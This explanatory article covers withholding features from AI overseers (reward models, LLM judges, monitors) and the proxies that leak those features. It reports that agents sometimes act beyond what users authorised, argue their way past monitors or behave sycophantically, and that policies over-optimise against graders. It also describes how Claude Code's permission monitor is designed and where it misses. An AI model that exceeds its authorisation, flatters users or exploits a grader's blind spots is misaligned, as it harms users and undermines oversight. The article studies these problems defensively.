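# Hiding features from an AI overseer, and the proxies that reveal them

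## What it means to hide a feature from an overseer

An overseer is a model that scores, judges or monitors the work of another model or of a person. Developers use overseers to train language models, to compare them, to rank job applicants and to stop software agents from running dangerous commands. An overseer may receive information that its designer does not want it to act on, and a common remedy is to remove that information from the input. Anonymous marking of exams is an earlier example of this remedy. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, recounts a randomised study in India in which teachers gave lower scores to exams that seemed to come from lower-caste children. An examiner who does not know who wrote an exam cannot directly mark it down for the writer's caste. Indirect influence is a greater concern with a statistical model, which can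 draw on any regularity in its input, including those no examiner would notice.

### Reward models, judges and monitors

A reward model is a model that developers train on preference labels to score answers. Each training example contains a prompt $x$, an answer $y^+$ that an annotator preferred and an answer $y^-$ that the annotator rejected. The reward model $r$ gives every answer a single number, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two such numbers into the probability that one answer beats the other:

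$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts $r$ to make the answers people preferred the likely winners, by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt matters, so adding ten points to every answer to that prompt would not change the probabilities.

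The labels are human judgements, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. The formula does not record why the annotator preferred an answer. If the preferred answers also tend to be longer, the reward model can fit the data better by scoring longer answers higher.

Developers then use the fitted reward model to train a language model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual pipeline: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit the reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. In the last stage, the language model is called the policy. It produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable.

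An LLM judge is a language model prompted, often with a rubric, to grade or compare answers or candidates. For example, in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) told eight language models to act as expert physicians, grade answers to 620 real clinical questions on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and then rank the answers from best to worst.

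A monitor reads an AI system's actions or text and flags or blocks some of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a widely used monitor, a prompted model that checks shell commands, web requests and other potentially damaging actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would use this monitor from August 2026. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the designers hide the agent's own messages and the output of its tools from the monitor, leaving only the user's messages and the bare commands, so that the agent cannot "talk the classifier into making a bad call".

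### What designers hide, and what stays behind

An employer who uses an overseer to rank job candidates and does not want gender to count might delete the gender field from the application form.

A similar worry arises when an LLM judge compares answers from several models, because its own may be among them. Researchers have repeatedly reported that judges rate their own output above that of others, which is called self-preference. To hide which model wrote each answer, the designer leaves the models' names off.

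Length is harder to hide because it is a property of the whole text, so a designer cannot delete it. Ansari and colleagues found that an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places better in a field of eight, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the list. Some of that advantage may be deserved, since completeness was among the criteria and a longer answer can cover more. A designer who doesn't want to reward padding has to make the answers equally long or correct the scores.

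Redaction means deleting or neutralising the explicit mentions of a withheld feature before the overseer receives the input. Emptying the gender field is redaction, and so is replacing "she" with "the candidate" in a reference letter. Redaction leaves proxies in place, which are remaining inputs that correlate with the withheld feature. A candidate's first name is an obvious proxy for gender. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, point out that combinations of features can also act as proxies, and give a person's browsing history as an example.

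If the other inputs, alone or combined, can predict the withheld feature, they contain a redundant encoding of it. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, a paper that catalogues discriminatory practices, Dwork and colleagues (2011) used the term for replacing an explicit test of group membership with one that is equivalent in practice. Their example is redlining, in which a lender refuses to serve whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or are people of colour. They add that a redundant encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody has recognised the encoding.

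The employer follows a rule that fairness research calls fairness through unawareness, under which a decision is fair if the protected attribute is not among its inputs. Any function $f: X \to \hat{Y}$ from a set of inputs $X$ to a decision $\hat{Y}$ satisfies the rule so long as the attribute $A$ is not in $X$. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists blindness, anti-classification and treatment parity as other names for the same idea. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) use "fairness through unawareness" only for deliberate omission, not for cases where the decision-maker lacks the data.

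*Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) calls unawareness the simplest definition of fairness and uses it as the baseline for comparing other methods, as much of the field has. Unawareness is also extremely easy to guarantee, since an auditor only has to read the list of inputs. But the condition covers only those inputs, and reading the list doesn't reveal what a model can infer from them. Kilbertus reports that researchers generally consider the rule insufficient in most applications, though some have defended it in certain settings.

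### Presence, recoverability and reliance

Arguments about hidden features often confuse whether the feature is in the input, whether someone can recover it from what remains, and whether it changes the output. Reading the input shows whether the feature is present. Recoverability is how well one can predict the feature from what the overseer still receives, and measuring it takes a separate classifier. Reliance is how much the overseer's output changes when the feature or its proxies change, and one can measure it only by observing the overseer's behaviour. Fairness through unawareness guarantees that the feature is absent, and its critics typically reply by showing that it is recoverable. The designer wanted to prevent reliance, and neither absence nor recoverability establishes how much of it there is.

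An experiment on self-preference shows how much the answers can differ. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted judges to assess something that carried no trace of writing style. They gave ten language models a pool of 200 ready-made, one-sentence story constraints and had each model pick the 20 it found most useful for one story, 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one.

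The input did not include the author's identity, but a simple classifier that compared each selection with its nearest neighbours named the right model 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The judges showed little sign of using this information. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher raw scores on average. But Chae and colleagues then controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that had put nearly all their ratings on two adjacent scores. The remaining advantage for a judge's own work was 0.003 of a point, which is indistinguishable from zero.

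That result depends somewhat on the exclusion, because with all ten judges included the advantage was 0.18 and statistically significant. A further analysis that kept all ten but let the effect differ between judges again found no significant self-preference overall, though the judges varied a good deal. Restoring information about the author to the input had a much clearer effect. Scores were 0.43 points higher when the prompt described a selection as the judge's own than when it attributed the selection to another language model, and whether the description was true made no detectable difference.

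Whether a feature can be recovered also depends on what is trying to recover it. The classifier had labelled examples of every model's choices to compare against, while the judges had none, and Chae and colleagues suspect the signal was too weak for the judges to recognise their own work.

Ordinary prose gives a judge more clues to a hidden feature. In the medical study, Ansari and colleagues withheld the authors' names and told the judges not to infer them. Each judge still ranked its own answers, on average, 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked the same answers. Naming the authors barely changed this gap and, if anything, narrowed it by 0.09 of a place, so hiding the names did little to remove the judges' preference for their own answers.

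Ansari and colleagues think that style, formatting or habits of reasoning are the more likely cause, although their experiment does not isolate any of these. A judge may well give a high rating to a layout that it also tends to produce, without identifying the author. There is some evidence that recognition matters too. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) asked judges separately which of two answers was their own. In the cases where self-preference did harm, they found a correlation of 0.63 between recognising an answer and preferring it. The correlation cannot show whether recognition leads to preference or the reverse, or whether some third property of the text causes both.

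### Trained or prompted, scoring or training

Whether an overseer relies on a proxy depends partly on where its standards came from. If developers trained it on labels, the labels are the first place to look. Ceccon and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that detects disease in chest X-rays. The model received no gender field, but a classifier trained to predict gender from the images reached an AUC of 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the original labels, the rates at which the disease model caught real disease in men and in women differed by only 0.01. When the researchers relabelled every diseased woman in the training data as healthy, the gap rose to 0.48. The kind of image and the recoverability of gender were the same in both runs, but after the relabelling, using gender helped the model match its training labels.

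Label bias is a systematic gap between the labels and the quality they are meant to record. A designer who trains an overseer can inspect the labels for this bias, but one who only prompts a pretrained model has no such labels for the task. That designer can change the instructions and the input, but otherwise has to accept the associations the model learned in its earlier training. The boundary between trained and prompted overseers is not sharp. *GRAM* (2025) describes reward models that are language models and output a preference between two answers, and *IRPM* (2026) surveys judge-style models that developers have trained further on preference data.

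The effect of an overseer's bias also depends on how its scores are used. Lambert notes that a reward model can rank several finished answers so that a developer keeps the best, or it can supply the reward in training. If an overseer that overrates long answers only ranks finished ones, it gets some rankings wrong but doesn't change the answers. If a policy trains against that overseer, the same bias pushes the policy to write longer answers, so the next batch differs from the one used to measure the bias. Unlike a job candidate's first name, a policy's choice of words changes in response to the scoring model. Lambert lists length bias among the known difficulties of the method, along with over-optimisation, in which the policy keeps gaining reward after its answers have stopped improving.

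### The main positions

People who design or study overseers disagree about how to keep a feature from influencing decisions. Some would withhold it, because an overseer cannot respond directly to what it never receives and anyone can check that the feature was left out. Others distrust withholding, because proxies may still reveal the feature while its absence from the input makes the result look free of its influence. A third group would let the overseer see the feature and then cancel its effect, for example by requiring that the decision would have been the same had the person's gender been different, or by averaging the scores for each version of the input. Proponents of concept erasure would edit the model's internal activations so that the feature can no longer be read from them. Still others would have the designer list the criteria the overseer may use and exclude everything else,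 rather than list what it must ignore.

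## The case for withholding the feature

The case for redaction rests on a guarantee that holds even for a large neural network whose workings nobody understands.

### What redaction guarantees

Write $R(x)$ for the redacted version of an input $x$, and $f$ for the rule by which the overseer turns what it receives into a score. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$R(x) = R(x') \;\Longrightarrow\; f(R(x)) = f(R(x'))$$

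If two inputs become identical after redaction, the overseer must score them alike. Suppose two reference letters are identical except that one says "she" where the other says "he". Once the employer's software replaces both words with "the candidate", the overseer receives the same letter twice and has no basis for scoring them differently. Some language models give slightly different outputs when run twice on the same text. With these models, the two letters still have the same distribution of scores, and any difference between their scores is due to chance.

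The guarantee needs no data and no assumption about how developers trained the overseer. It also holds for any new model that receives the same redacted input, whereas a designer who has only measured an overseer's bias must measure it again after every update.

Two applicants almost never have identical letters, so the guarantee rarely applies to a pair of real people. It is more useful as a claim that one applicant's score would have been the same if only the deleted words had been different. It does not cover differences that remain after redaction. If one letter also praises the candidate for captaining a women's rowing team, the overseer may score the two letters differently, for good reasons or bad ones. The guarantee also assumes that the software finds every mention it is supposed to remove.

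### Why an instruction is no substitute

An easier option would be to leave the feature in the input and tell the judge to ignore it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests this by comparing a model's answers when it is told to disregard race and gender with its answers when it never receives them.

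Christian and Mazor started with an existing set of 70 scenarios, each calling for a yes or no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or grant a promotion. They dropped five flawed ones, including two in which "yes" was the worse outcome for the person. In the remaining 65, "yes" is always the better outcome. They turned these into templates in which only race, gender and the grammar that depends on them varied. Two genders and four races gave 520 variants. A blind version of each scenario mentioned neither attribute and referred to the person as "they". The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and GPT-4.1, a much more capable commercial one.

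The researchers recorded how strongly each model leaned towards "yes", measured in logits:

$$\ell = \log \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

A value of zero means the two answers are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. For every variant, the researchers then calculated how far the model's answer was from its answer to the blind version, in either direction.

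| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Question about what it would decide "if you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Full version, then a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

With no special instruction, GPT-4.1's answers were typically 3.85 logits from its blind answers, a 47-fold difference in the odds. Every instruction increased the distance for both models. The most direct request for the blind answer increased it most, more than doubling it for GPT-4.1 and quadrupling it for Qwen.

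The instructions somewhat reduced the average differences between groups. But both models still gave more favourable answers about Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's tilt towards women became slightly stronger under two. In some individual cases, the preference reversed. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 initially favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits, but favoured female applicants by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender.

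For the last row of the table, the researchers presented the full scenario, inserted a correctly redacted version as if the model had written it, and told the model to consider only that version. They no longer found a significant effect of race or gender on the answers. But the answers were still far from the blind ones, with GPT-4.1 leaning more towards "yes" overall and Qwen more towards "no". A redacted text therefore doesn't produce a blind judgement if the original is still in the conversation.

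The distances combine differences between groups with general shifts towards "yes" or "no", and the added instructions may cause some of those shifts merely by changing the wording of the prompt. They also don't measure how many verdicts flipped, since a model that moves from 10 logits to 6 still answers "yes". Both models are well behind the current frontier and had to answer in one word without reasoning first. Christian and Mazor doubt that greater capability will solve the problem, because a more capable model would also have a more capable self to simulate. Their argument is reasonable, but two models are too few to test it.

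### Putting the question to a blind copy

A person who has seen a candidate's photograph cannot choose to forget it, but a language model can send a question to a copy of itself that has never received the withheld information. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for doing this. The model writes a new prompt, a copy with an empty context answers it, and the tool returns the answer to the original conversation.

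The models did not use the tool often. Qwen called a copy 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24% when told to ignore race and gender, and they almost never did when told not to discriminate. Their redactions were also incomplete. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of its calls under the "ignore" instruction and in 18% under "if you didn't know". Qwen left them in 78% and 65%, and some of its prompts still named the race or gender. A copy that reads "her application" can tell the applicant's gender, so the redaction guarantee did not hold for many of these calls.

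Christian and Mazor therefore gave each model the answers from a copy of itself that had received correctly redacted prompts. Both models mostly adopted these answers. Their final answers were closer to the blind ones than under any other method, and no significant group differences remained. The extra call uses more computing time and delays the answer.

A second experiment, on sycophancy (the tendency of language models to side with their users), showed why it matters which copy gives the final answer. The researchers wrote 60 disputes, with an account from each party, and varied only which account the prompt labelled as the user's. This label moved Qwen's answer by an average of 16.10 logits in the user's favour, and GPT-4.1's by 9.34. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected and ended up 5.94 logits against the user. For the blind copies, the researchers replaced "my side"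 and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q".

Both models again usually followed the blind verdict, but they did so more often when it favoured the user. Qwen followed it in 94% of those cases and 89% of the others, and GPT-4.1 in 83% and 76%. The remaining sycophancy was much smaller than under any of the instructions, though still significant. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had the unbiased answer and overrode it. The deferral rates show that the user's identity still affected the outcome, but they can't establish that the models were knowingly sycophantic. Either way, a designer who wants the guarantee has to use the blind copy's answer as the verdict, because the guarantee doesn't cover a result that a model with the withheld feature can revise.

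### Comparing blind and sighted answers

Running an overseer both with and without a feature also shows how much the feature affects its output. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) proposes this comparison as a routine check for language models that rank named things, because a model told to rank candidates by the supplied data may also use what it learned about the famous ones in training. The analyst replaces each name with a code, gives the coded and original data to the same model in separate fresh sessions, and compares the two rankings.

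For each of four cancers, Cuccarese asked a Claude model to pick the 20 most promising drug targets from 100 genes, using only numerical features. Replacing the gene names with codes changed 16% of the top 20 on average. In colorectal cancer, the well-known gene KRAS ranked first under its own name and fifth as "Gene_088", and the model justified the higher ranking by citing existing drugs that were not in the data. Every approved drug target among the candidates appeared in both top 20s. When the model ranked about 500 large American companies as investments, hiding the names changed roughly 35% of the top 20.

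The method tests only the influence of the name. As Cuccarese notes, a 42% mutation rate in colorectal cancer is enough to identify KRAS, so a model may recognise the gene behind the code. If it does, the comparison will understate how much the gene's fame matters. The study also did not compare two blind runs with each other, so random variation between runs may account for some of the changes. The investment test is more convincing on this point because some companies moved in the same direction in most of its five runs.

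Cuccarese does not claim that the blind rankings were better. When a model uses prior information that a gene is a good drug target, that information may be true and relevant. The analyst can see from the comparison that the name affected the rankings, but has to decide whether it should have.

### A monitor that does not read the agent's explanations

Claude Code's auto mode withholds a different kind of feature from its permission classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's bare commands. Its designers want the classifier to judge a command by what the command does and what the user asked for, regardless of the agent's reasons. In March 2026, Anthropic gave the example of an agent arguing that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. The designers also withhold the output of the agent's tools, because files and web pages can contain hostile instructions.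 The classifier has to treat two sessions with the same user messages and commands alike, however persuasive the agent was in one of them.

Anthropic also tried giving the classifier more information and less. Adding the agent's messages and the tool output made it worse at catching "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting remote branches of a code repository after a vague request to clean up. Giving it only the agent's commands produced the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly requested. The designers settled on giving it the user's messages and the agent's commands.

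This comparison supports withholding, but Anthropic gives no figures for the two alternatives. The fuller version also added both the messages and the tool output, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Anthropic suspects that the shorter transcript helps partly because it is easier to read and partly because it leaves the agent less room to frame its actions. Only the second reason is a benefit of blinding itself.

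The classifier runs a quick filter, then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, though this figure is rough because each action accounts for about two percentage points. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent, so these errors came mainly from misinterpreting information it had. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorise overwriting the history of a shared repository.

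Withholding also hides provenance, meaning where something came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's identifier in a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback to protect against hostile text.

The August 2026 post includes newer results, but no new miss rate for the 52 real cases. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected these commands 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. This compares the whole system with people who were clicking through prompts, so it does not isolate the effect of withholding.

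After tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic gave the classifier more context about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%, while Anthropic still withheld the agent's own account of what it was doing. Training a policy against a blinded grader raises further problems, because the policy can adapt to what the grader still receives.

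### Race-blind charging

Prosecutors in the United States decide whether to charge a suspect based largely on a police report, which often mentions the suspect's race. In *Blind Justice* (2021), Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues built software that masks race, hair and eye colour, names, and locations in these reports, and introduced it at a large district attorney's office. A prosecutor first read the masked report and recorded a provisional decision. A day or two later, the same prosecutor reviewed the full file and made the final decision, explaining any change in writing.

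The researchers tested whether race was still recoverable by asking a team member who knew the office's reports to guess, from about 400 masked reports, whether a Black suspect was involved. They scored the guesses by AUC, on which chance gives 0.5. The annotator reached 0.65 when rating reports one at a time and 0.70 when choosing between two. A model given only the alleged crime, which a prosecutor has to know, reached 0.63, so the annotator had gained little from the rest of the report. But a model trained on the masked reports reached 0.75, so the reports still contained clues that the annotator missed and an experienced prosecutor might find. A model given names, locations and the unmasked text reached 0.92.

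The masking had no clear effect on decisions. Prosecutors charged 57% of the cases that had a blind review and 52% of those that did not. After adjustment for differences between the cases, the odds of a charge with a blind review were 0.9 times the odds without one (confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). An analysis of the six previous years had found little sign that the office treated suspects differently by race, so redaction may have had little to correct. The pilot therefore can't show what redaction would do in an office with a serious bias. The final decision was also not blind, and it differed from the provisional one in about a third of cases.

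California later adopted the idea statewide. A 2022 law requires prosecutors to make an initial decision from a narrative that omits explicit mentions of race, people's names and descriptions of skin colour. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) evaluated bc2, a tool they developed for this purpose, which prosecutors used on at least 119,030 cases in 2025. In a test on reports from 88 jurisdictions, 3.3% of the narratives still contained something that the law requires the tool to remove. Counting locations, which bc2 also targets, an early version had left at least one racial clue in 30% of narratives, partly because it overlooked police abbreviations such as "W/F" for a white woman. Corrections reduced this figure to 6.7%.

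The researchers then asked how much an ideal redaction would conceal. A language model rated each narrative for clues to race, from names and neighbourhoods to clothing and ways of speaking, and a statistical model used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was non-white. Within a county, the AUC was 0.821 with every clue available. It fell to 0.702 without the items that the law covers, and to 0.627 when locations and further physical descriptions were also removed, as bc2 does. Full compliance with the law would still leave a good deal of information about race in the report, about 43% of it from items that bc2 can remove. Walia and colleagues recommend adding those items to the law, but they would not remove everything that correlates with race, since details such as a victim's exact words may matter to the case.

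These figures measure recoverability, not whether prosecutors act on the clues that remain. A randomised trial could help answer that question. Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko (2024) registered a trial under the same title as the earlier study, *Blind Justice*. They planned to test whether the software reduces bias in charging or has unintended effects, such as higher charging rates for everyone. Walia and colleagues reported in September 2026 that a trial of race-blind charging had recently finished, but they did not report its findings.

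### Anonymous job applications

Field experiments on anonymous CVs do measure decisions. In one of the best known, the French public employment service began in 2009 to offer firms CVs without the applicant's name, address, gender, nationality, age, photograph or family details. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, found that this made firms less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports in *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)* that 62% of the invited firms agreed to take part, and that a random draw decided which of their vacancies would receive anonymous CVs. The interview rate for minority candidates was below that for others by 2.4 percentage points with ordinary CVs and by 13 points with anonymous ones, and the gap in hiring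 grew by 3.7 points.

The most likely explanation is that the firms that volunteered had already been more willing to interview and hire minority candidates than those that declined. They also seem to have made allowances for gaps in a minority candidate's work history. Anonymous resumes still showed the gaps but hid the candidate's minority status, which was the reason for the allowance. The French government abandoned the policy in 2015. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* points out, however, that a compulsory scheme would also cover firms less open to minority candidates and might work quite differently.

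In 2020 the City of Helsinki made anonymous hiring compulsory for 13 job titles. Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola (2023), in *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, compared these jobs with others in the city before and during the pilot. They estimate that anonymity eliminated the hiring gap between applicants with foreign-sounding names and those with Finnish ones. It made no detectable difference to the gender of the people hired, or to their later pay and time in the job. The estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 62 hires under the anonymous procedure.

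Helsinki's result fits the idea that the French trial failed because its firms were volunteers, but the two schemes also hid different information. The Finnish managers did not see applicants' language skills, the names of their schools or universities, or the exact dates of their earlier jobs. Language skills and schools could have served as proxies for foreign origin, and hiding the dates would have made career gaps harder to notice. The use of volunteers and the difference in what was hidden might each explain part of the contrast.

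In both countries employers learned who the candidates were at the interview. Kanninen and colleagues report that in a similar Swedish setting, anonymity equalised the chances of an interview but helped only women, not immigrants, get the job. These trials also cannot establish how language models treat anonymised CVs, since a model may detect different clues from a human reader.

### The argument from procedure

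Some people support withholding a trait whether or not it changes who gets hired or charged. They believe it is wrong to treat someone differently because of their race, and that a decision that avoids doing so is better for that reason alone. American law contains a version of this principle. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that a decision motivated by a defendant's race violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. People who hold this view would not see the unchanged charging rates in the researchers' pilot as a failure.

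A related argument is that people are more likely to trust a decision if they know the decision-maker couldn't see the feature. Jeff Reisig, a California district attorney, told Law360 that race-blind charging strengthens public confidence whatever the data eventually show. But trust is itself an outcome that researchers can measure, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that race-blind charging could also reduce it, since many people dislike the involvement of algorithms in such decisions.

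Some people who worry about racial disparities criticize the procedural view. The law review article *Justice without Sight* cites research by Hannah Shaffer on 336,000 cases in North Carolina. When prosecutors blamed racial bias for disparities in the system, Black defendants with criminal records in their cases were imprisoned at lower rates than comparable white defendants. Shaffer warns that blinding these prosecutors could widen disparities, because they could no longer compensate for bias at earlier stages. The disagreement is partly about values, because people who care most about the final disparities may welcome this compensation even though anyone who objects to all uses of race will reject it.

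Withholding the feature may also lead to treatment that is equal but harsh. Walia and colleagues suggest that a prosecutor in a county where most suspects belong to a disadvantaged group might assume that every anonymous suspect does, and judge all of them more severely.

Removing race from the report is not enough to satisfy the procedural argument. A prosecutor who guesses the suspect's race from the neighbourhood and acts on the guess has used race, even though the report never mentioned it. Considering the neighbourhood because it bears on the alleged crime is not necessarily using race, even if the two are correlated.

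## The argument that proxies restore what was removed

A prosecutor who can't see a suspect's race may still guess it from their neighbourhood. A statistical model can produce the same result without anyone guessing or intending it, and without any rule that mentions race. Researchers have raised this objection to redaction since at least 2008, first about individual rules that looked suspicious and later about hiding attributes in general.

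### From redlining to redundant encoding

In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) studied rules that software extracts from past decisions, such as a rule that people from a certain neighbourhood are bad credit risks. They showed that deleting every discriminatory attribute from the data is not enough to stop the rules from discriminating, because background knowledge can link a neutral-looking rule to a protected group.

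*Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010) illustrates the argument with invented figures for New York. A lender's records put 95% of applicants from one neighbourhood in the bad credit class, against 25% across the city. The records don't mention race, but census data show that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are black. If the applicants have the same racial makeup as the residents, then out of every 100 applicants, 95 are in the bad credit class and 80 are black. Even if the five applicants outside that class are all black, the other 75 black applicants are in it. That is 93.75% of black applicants, or 3.75 times the city's rate.

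This compares black residents with the whole city, not with their white neighbours, who may fare just as badly. It also leaves out black New Yorkers who live elsewhere. Drawing conclusions about a whole group also requires knowing what share of the group the rule affects. Ruggieri and colleagues proved a theorem that uses both this share and the group's share of the people affected. They tried it on a German credit dataset after setting aside the data on sex and marital status. In one narrow category of borrowers, 2.7% had a bad rating overall, but 16.7% of those aged about 30 or younger did. Almost all of these younger borrowers (95%) were women who were or had been married, and 70% of such women in the category were in the younger group. Given these figures, the theorem implies that such women received bad ratings at least 3.19 times as often as the category as a whole. The actual ratio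 was 3.37.

In that example, an auditor already knows how the proxy relates to the group. Dwork and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness*, worried more about links that nobody has noticed. They list six harmful practices. Four are open discrimination, redundant encoding, redlining, and cutting off business with any segment of the population in which the protected group is overrepresented, even if the group is a minority there. In the other two, a company chooses individuals in bad faith. It might pick poorly qualified members of a group to give the group a bad record, or reject one outstanding candidate from outside the group so that it can deny being biased.

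Dwork and colleagues' main example of redundant encoding is a Facebook profile. Deleting a man's sex and the sex he is interested in from his profile would almost surely not conceal that he is gay, because an earlier study had predicted men's sexual orientation from that of their male friends. They write that months of online activity may contain such information "holographically", meaning it is spread through the whole history, so a designer has no single item to delete.

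*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects fairness through unawareness, which means withholding the protected attribute from the model, because of redundant encodings, other features that predict the attribute. It proposes testing the decisions instead. Its criterion, equalized odds, requires the decision to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same true outcome. A bank meets it by approving reliable borrowers at the same rate in every group, and future defaulters at the same rate in every group. An auditor needs only the decisions, the outcomes and the attribute, so the test works even if the bank keeps its model secret.

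However, the test depends on accurate outcome data. Hardt and colleagues count it as an advantage that a perfect predictor of the outcome always passes. This is a weakness for an overseer trained on biased labels, because a reward model that copied the labellers' bias exactly would also pass if the auditor used the same labels. Hardt and colleagues also prove that no test based only on these three quantities can distinguish certain situations that most people would judge differently.

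The existence of proxies does not explain why an overseer would use them, however, or how much of the hidden feature's influence would survive.

### Why a blind predictor averages over the hidden feature

Let $Y$ be the label that the overseer learns to predict, $A$ the withheld feature and $X$ everything the overseer still receives. If training penalises squared errors, the best prediction for any input is the average label among all cases with that input. With and without $A$, the best predictors are

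$$\mu(x,a) = E[Y \mid X=x, A=a], \qquad \mu(x) = E[Y \mid X=x]$$

To relate them, take all the cases that look the same to the blind overseer, those with $X=x$, and sort them by the value of $A$. The average label in each group is $\mu(x,a)$, and each group's share of the cases is $P(A=a \mid X=x)$. The overall average is the average of the group averages, weighted by their shares:

$$\mu(x) = \sum_a \mu(x,a)\, P(A=a \mid X=x)$$

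*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) applies this formula to insurance, where $Y$ is the cost of a customer's claims and $A$ might be the customer's gender. The trouble comes from the weights, which are the probabilities that a well-informed person would give to each gender after reading the rest of the file. The best blind price is therefore the price an insurer would get by estimating those probabilities from the file and using them to average the prices for men and women.

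Training the model to match the labels is enough to push its predictions towards these averages. The model doesn't have to go through these steps or store an estimate of gender, but once trained as an overseer, it behaves as if it were using its best guess of $A$, even if nobody designed it to. The formula describes an ideal predictor with unlimited data. A real overseer only approximates it, and the approximation generally improves with more data and a more capable model.

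### A bonus for long answers

Suppose that labellers score answers for quality but add 2 points to every long answer, however good it is. Half of all answers are long. Bullet points appear in 90% of long answers and 10% of short ones, and neither length nor bullet points have anything to do with quality. The designer hides length, so the reward model receives only an accurate measure of quality and a note of whether the answer has bullet points. (A real reward model usually reads the whole text and could work out the length directly.)

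Out of 200 answers, 100 have bullet points, and 90 of these are long. Of the 100 without bullet points, 10 are long. The labellers' bonus therefore averages 1.8 points for answers with bullet points and 0.2 for answers without them. To match the labels as well as possible, the reward model has to give bullet points a weight of

$$2 \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 1.6 \text{ points}$$

The labellers did not care about bullet points at all, and a reward model that could see length would give them no weight.

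Suppose a second marker, such as headings, appears at the same rates and is independent of bullet points among answers of the same length. An answer with both markers then has a probability of $0.81/(0.81+0.01)$, or about 98.8%, of being long.

| Markers in the answer | Probability that it is long | Predicted bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 98.8% | 1.98 |
| One | 50% | 1.00 |
| Neither | 1.2% | 0.02 |

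Answers with both markers now outscore equally good answers with neither by about 1.95 points, nearly all of the original bonus. But the weight on bullet points alone has fallen from 1.6 to 0.98, because headings now carry part of the information. A designer who monitored only the bullet points would conclude that the bias had shrunk.

Hiding length reduces the average advantage of long answers in this example. A long answer without bullet points loses most of its bonus, and a short answer with them gains one that no labeller would have given it. When bullet points are the only marker, long answers receive an average bonus of 1.64 points and short ones 0.36, so the advantage falls from 2 points to 1.28. With both markers, it falls to 1.56. In general, when the labels contain a fixed bonus for $A$, the share of the average advantage that remains after hiding $A$ equals the share of the variance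 in $A$ that the other inputs explain. This is 64% with one marker and 78% with two.

The result also depends on how common long answers are. If only one in ten answers were long, half of the answers with bullet points would be long, and the weight on bullet points would be about 1 point.

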